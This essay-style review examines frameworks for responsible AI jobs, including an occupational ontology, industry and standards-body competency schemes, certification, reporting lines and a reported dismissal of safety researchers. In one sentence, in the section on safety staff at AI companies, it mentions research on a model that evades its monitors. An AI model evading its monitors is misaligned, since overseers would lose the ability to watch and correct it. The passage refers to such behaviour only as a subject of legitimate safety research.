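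At the one organization visited, giving everyone responsibility for ethics achieved little when most people thought it irrelevant to their work. Having specialists didn't help much either, because they could not get their colleagues to take part. One visit cannot settle the question, but interviews with enthusiasts could easily miss these problems. Dividing the responsibility also makes it easier to pass to someone else. A technology developer told Do-Ngoc and Carmel that ethics was a matter for whoever applies a technology, not for whoever builds it.

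The data scientists' indifference may not be permanent. Nahar and colleagues later tested whether stories could engage people like them. They used a language model to write surprising stories about serious harm that a practitioner's own system might cause, then ran an experiment with 29 practitioners, most of whom had no particular commitment to responsible AI. In an exercise on identifying possible harms, those who read the surprising stories spent about ten times as long as those who read more ordinary ones, and they recognized a wider range of harms. The experiment did not establish whether they later built their systems differently.

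## Using the ontology to staff teams and build a profession

In *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner*, Rismani and Moon advise employers to build teams from several disciplines and to hire people who can communicate across them. They base this advice on a comparison between job advertisements, which listed skills from many disciplines at once, and the people who held such jobs, who had often specialized in one or two and learned to work with the rest. An employer could look for the full range of skills across the team instead of in each recruit. Many of the managers they interviewed had done roughly that, and offered training on the job.

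Rismani and Moon also want company leaders to create incentives, provide resources and explain to employees why the work matters. They base this on interviewees who had to keep justifying their jobs to colleagues and often had little money to do them. The advice is sound but vague, because a chief executive could satisfy it by funding the work or just by giving a speech about it. Rismani and Moon also don't describe an incentive that has worked. Deng and colleagues give a more specific example, the documentation targets they found at some companies.

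The main suggestion for educators is to turn the competencies into learning objectives and then find out which teaching methods achieve them. Most competencies would need rewriting first. The data scientist's entry, for example, includes something like "familiar with algorithmic impact assessments", and a teacher couldn't work out from that what a student should be able to do. A usable objective might be that a student can use a set of past applications to compare how often a hiring model recommends men and women, and can explain the result to a lawyer.

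It would be easier for students to practise explaining with a law student in the room. Rismani and Moon suggest something similar and point to health care, where educators have experience teaching people from different disciplines together. They also recommend leadership training, because practitioners often have to persuade people who don't report to them. Rismani and Moon did not study any courses, so both ideas are reasonable guesses about teaching rather than findings.

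Rismani and Moon think governments could help by adding these roles to official taxonomies of occupations and by giving resources to small and medium-sized companies. The closest entries they found were data scientists, database architects and information security analysts in O*NET, and data protection officers and corporate social responsibility managers in ESCO. An official entry would give recruiters and colleges a common name for the job and let statisticians count the people who do it. The entry could become outdated, though, because official lists tend to change slowly and Rismani and Moon expect the roles to keep changing.

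### An illustration: staffing a hiring model

A hypothetical company with 400 employees has built a model that ranks job applicants. Before launch, it has to test the model for bias, work out which regulations apply, and start an internal programme so that later products go through the same checks. It can look up each of these tasks in the ontology.

| Task | Occupations with this task in their entry |
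|---|---|
| Test the model for bias | Data scientist; engineer |
| Interpret regulation | Policy analyst; data scientist; researcher in law, philosophy and social science |
| Start an internal programme | Manager; director |

The data scientist appears twice, so the company could manage with two hires, a data scientist and a manager. That would be risky if the legal questions were difficult, because someone with only a quantitative degree may know little about discrimination law. The company could buy legal advice as needed if it recruits in one country, but a policy analyst would be a sensible third hire if it recruits in several. The company can probably wait to hire an engineer until it has more models, since engineers mainly build testing tools and workflows for other teams to reuse.

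Using the ontology to staff a team is better than advertising for one "AI ethicist" to do everything. However, the ontology gives no guidance on how large the team should be, whom it should report to or whether it can delay a launch. Rismani and Moon asked interviewees whom they managed and reported to, but left reporting lines out of the ontology.

Suppose that two weeks before the launch, the data scientist finds that the model recommends women at three quarters of the rate for men. The manager wants to postpone, but the head of sales does not. The ontology doesn't specify who decides. Its entry for the manager could even support launching on time, because employers wanted managers who remove obstacles to success, and the head of sales may well see the bias test as an obstacle.

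### Who answers for the decision

*Mapping the Responsible AI Profession* (2025), a report by techUK, a British trade association with about 1,000 members, treats this as a problem for the whole field. It found that organizations do not agree on where responsible AI staff belong, what authority they should hold or how they should work with development teams. The report takes its description of the job from Rismani and Moon, then goes further by calling for clear mandates and direct reporting lines to leadership. According to a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the mandates should come with enough authority to influence AI development before problems occur.

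At the invented company, a direct line to the chief executive would at least get the disagreement heard. "Enough authority" is harder to apply, because it could mean a seat at the launch meeting or a veto.

techUK is also worried that ethics work may drift into compliance, with staff completing regulatory checklists instead of thinking about the product. It wants professional bodies to set boundaries between ethics, audit and compliance. The worry seems justified, given the team in Nahar and colleagues' study that filled in its templates afterwards to satisfy clients.

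SFIA, an international competency framework for digital work, separates a job's skills from its level of responsibility because titles alone do not define accountability. Its seven levels range from following instructions to setting an organization's strategy. For example, four people at a company may all need to understand risk but be responsible for different decisions. An engineer at level 4 may implement the controls that monitor a model, while a governance lead at level 5 makes sure that the company requires such controls. An executive at level 6 may start a company-wide policy on AI risk, and a board member at level 7 decides how much risk the company will accept.

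SFIA's guidance also separates four kinds of work: building and running AI systems, setting rules and judging risk, helping staff adopt the technology, and auditing independently. Auditors must not design or repair the controls they audit. By this standard the ontology has a weakness, because its data scientist both builds models and tests them for fairness. In a company with two responsible AI staff, the same person could easily end up judging their own work. Full separation is expensive for such a small company, but the company could let the data scientist run routine tests and pay an outside auditor to check the model before launch.

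In *AI Governance Skills Framework*, published in September 2026, Casovan describes how the IAPP, a professional association for people who work in digital governance, sorted AI governance work into eight types: policy, governance, technical, product, ethics, risk, legal and assurance. The association combined its own job and salary surveys from 2023 to 2026 with public job profiles collected between January and July 2026. The profiles came from several regions and industries, and all explicitly called for AI governance work.

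The IAPP gives legal work its own type, which fills the ontology's gap for practising lawyers. It also describes the executives responsible for oversight separately from the professionals who do the daily work. In the hiring example, this would prompt the company to name an executive who is responsible for the launch. The executive could still overrule the manager, but it would be clear afterwards who had done so.

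Casovan reports that many of the job profiles had overlapping responsibilities, and that product, legal, engineering and policy teams can duplicate one another's work when nobody has divided it. Rismani and Moon's occupations also overlap (see the table above). This is convenient for a company that can afford only a couple of people, but it becomes a nuisance in a larger team.

### How good a practitioner has to be

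The ontology lists skills without grading them by level, apart from some remarks about senior positions. A recruiter therefore can't tell from it how much a junior data scientist needs to know about regulation, or what the same person should know five years later.

*Data and artificial intelligence ethicist*, published by Government Digital and Data, describes one role in the UK civil service. It covers four levels of seniority, from data and AI ethicist to head of data and AI ethics, and ten skills, each graded as awareness, working, practitioner or expert. In applied social sciences, for example, the most junior ethicist must be able to explain concepts from fields such as economics or anthropology. A senior ethicist uses those concepts, with support, to challenge the assumptions of a data science project, and a lead ethicist does so without support. A teacher could turn these descriptions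 into learning objectives with little rewriting.

The civil service first published the role in August 2022, but the description had no level for beginners until August 2026, when it added the two lower levels. The change partly addresses another of techUK's complaints, the lack of structured career paths, at least within government.

The ten skills do not include programming, which private employers often wanted even from researchers in law and philosophy. The civil service puts more weight on communication and on understanding how technology affects different groups. This difference is a reason not to copy a framework from one kind of employer to another. Ethicists at the four levels support, advise, guide and advocate, and the head sets standards, but their listed responsibilities do not include refusing or delaying a project, so the description does not help a practitioner who wants to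 stop one.

A broader European framework appeared in 2026 as a workshop agreement, which the standards body CEN can produce faster than a full standard. It describes jobs across AI, including data engineers, product managers and educators, and links them to courses. In the February draft of CEN's *AI Professional Role Profiles and Educational Profiles* (2026), the participants described the framework as a "structured snapshot" that would need revision, and Rismani and Moon also called their ontology a "snapshot".

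SFIA's *Illustrative levelled role archetypes for CWA 18398 AI Professional Role Profiles* matches the jobs in the European agreement to SFIA's seven levels. The responsible AI officer, who carries out ethical reviews and impact assessments, starts at level 4, where people work autonomously and supervise others. AI compliance officers and AI risk managers start at level 3. If employers follow this pattern, graduates may have to enter through compliance or risk and move into responsible AI later, which could strengthen the drift towards checklists that techUK fears. But SFIA presents the levels only as a starting point, and employers can create junior positions, as the civil service has done.

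### Who counts as qualified

Rismani and Moon treated anyone who held a relevant job as a practitioner. Cocchiaro and Morley (2024), in *Who is an AI Ethicist?*, started from what the job ought to demand. They argued that AI ethicists should be experts and used a rule of thumb to identify them. They then considered what kind of moral expertise the job involves by comparing AI ethicists with health care ethics consultants, who advise hospitals on difficult cases. Clark (2024), in *Good discussion paper on the Role and Expertise of AI Ethicists*, a sympathetic blog post about the work, called the state of the field "a mess" and wondered where all the people calling themselves AI ethicists had come from.

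This challenge to the ontology is useful because a framework based on employers' advertisements and staff will repeat their mistake if they have hired the wrong people. But requiring moral expertise from everyone would exclude many people who do useful work, such as an engineer who builds a good bias test. That requirement makes more sense for the person who advises on what the company ought to do.

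Europe now has a formal standard, EN 18274, for that adviser. The Estonian edition, EVS's *Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists* (2026), took effect on 17 August 2026. The September 2025 draft, CEN's *Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists* (2025), lists eleven competences, including ethical reasoning, mediation, auditing, impact assessment, staff training and stakeholder management. The final text may differ in places.

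The committee chose the competences after consulting companies, government agencies, consumer associations and other nongovernmental organizations. This gives the public's interests a better chance of influencing the result than job postings do. But the draft puts all eleven competences into a single role, and somebody who can audit a model, design a course and settle a dispute between stakeholders is close to the "ethics unicorn". Rismani and Moon's division into occupations looks more practical.

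Under the draft, AI ethicists are mainly advisers, and the organization's leaders make the final decisions. The ethicist's contract must secure the independence needed to do the job, and the ethicist should set up safeguards for whistle-blowers. Yet the organization alone decides what the ethicist is responsible for. An employer could therefore guarantee the ethicist's independence by contract and still never show them its most controversial product.

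CEN intended the standard as a basis for certification. The draft sets no levels of proficiency, so a certifier would have to decide how well a candidate must perform. Candidates can show their knowledge through qualifications and experience, and must also show that they can carry out the tasks. This may suit people like Rismani and Moon's interviewees, who had taught themselves on the job, better than it suits newcomers with no relevant qualifications or experience.

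The IAPP already sells certification and training, so it has a commercial interest in how employers define the job, although this does not make its framework wrong. techUK found that employers have little guidance on which credentials indicate real expertise, and it recommends flexible certification that recognizes several routes into the work. That seems right, because lawyers, philosophers and statisticians have all done the job.

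Even a well-run certification exam can show only that a person meets a framework's requirements. Testing whether certified people do better work would require comparing their performance with that of uncertified people, which is close to the validation step that Rismani and Moon left for later. Until someone makes that comparison, an employer would be unwise to reject a strong candidate for lacking a certificate.

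### Safety staff at the leading AI companies

The ontology applies fairly well to some AI safety staff at companies such as OpenAI. The technical researchers it describes study safety and alignment as well as fairness, and the engineers build tools to test for both and help establish a safety culture. Researchers probably need much the same basic skills, such as programming, machine learning and explaining results to executives, whether they study biased recommendations or a model that evades its monitors.

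The ontology is a poorer match for newer kinds of safety work, which the job postings Rismani and Moon studied barely covered. SFIA's list of jobs in the European agreement includes an AI safety specialist who assesses risks from design to operation, a monitoring specialist who watches how models behave in use, and an incident lead who coordinates investigations and reports to regulators. A laboratory that planned its safety staff from the ontology alone could easily overlook the last two.

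The companies that build the most capable models also face more specific expectations about who is responsible for risk. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from the European Commission's digital department, analyses a commitment in the EU's code for general-purpose AI. Under it, these companies must assign four responsibilities for systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. They must also give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power.

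This is much more precise than Rismani and Moon's advice to provide resources. Computing power matters particularly because a safety researcher who can't run experiments on a large model may be unable to do the job. The four responsibilities don't correspond to occupations, however, since a technical researcher might belong to support and monitoring at one company and to assurance at another. A laboratory would therefore need the code to assign the duties and something like the ontology to decide whom to hire for them.

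A list of competencies cannot settle questions of authority and protection, such as those in a dispute at OpenAI in October 2026. According to the Associated Press story *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026), the company dismissed three safety researchers for a "breach of trust" and said they had violated policies on sensitive information. The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator, although talking to METR was his job. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

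The three disagreed with their employer about what they could share and with whom. Neither account concerns whether they had the skills for their jobs, so the case does not test the ontology. CEN's draft standard might not have prevented the disagreement, since it requires an AI ethicist both to be independent and to keep the company's information strictly confidential.
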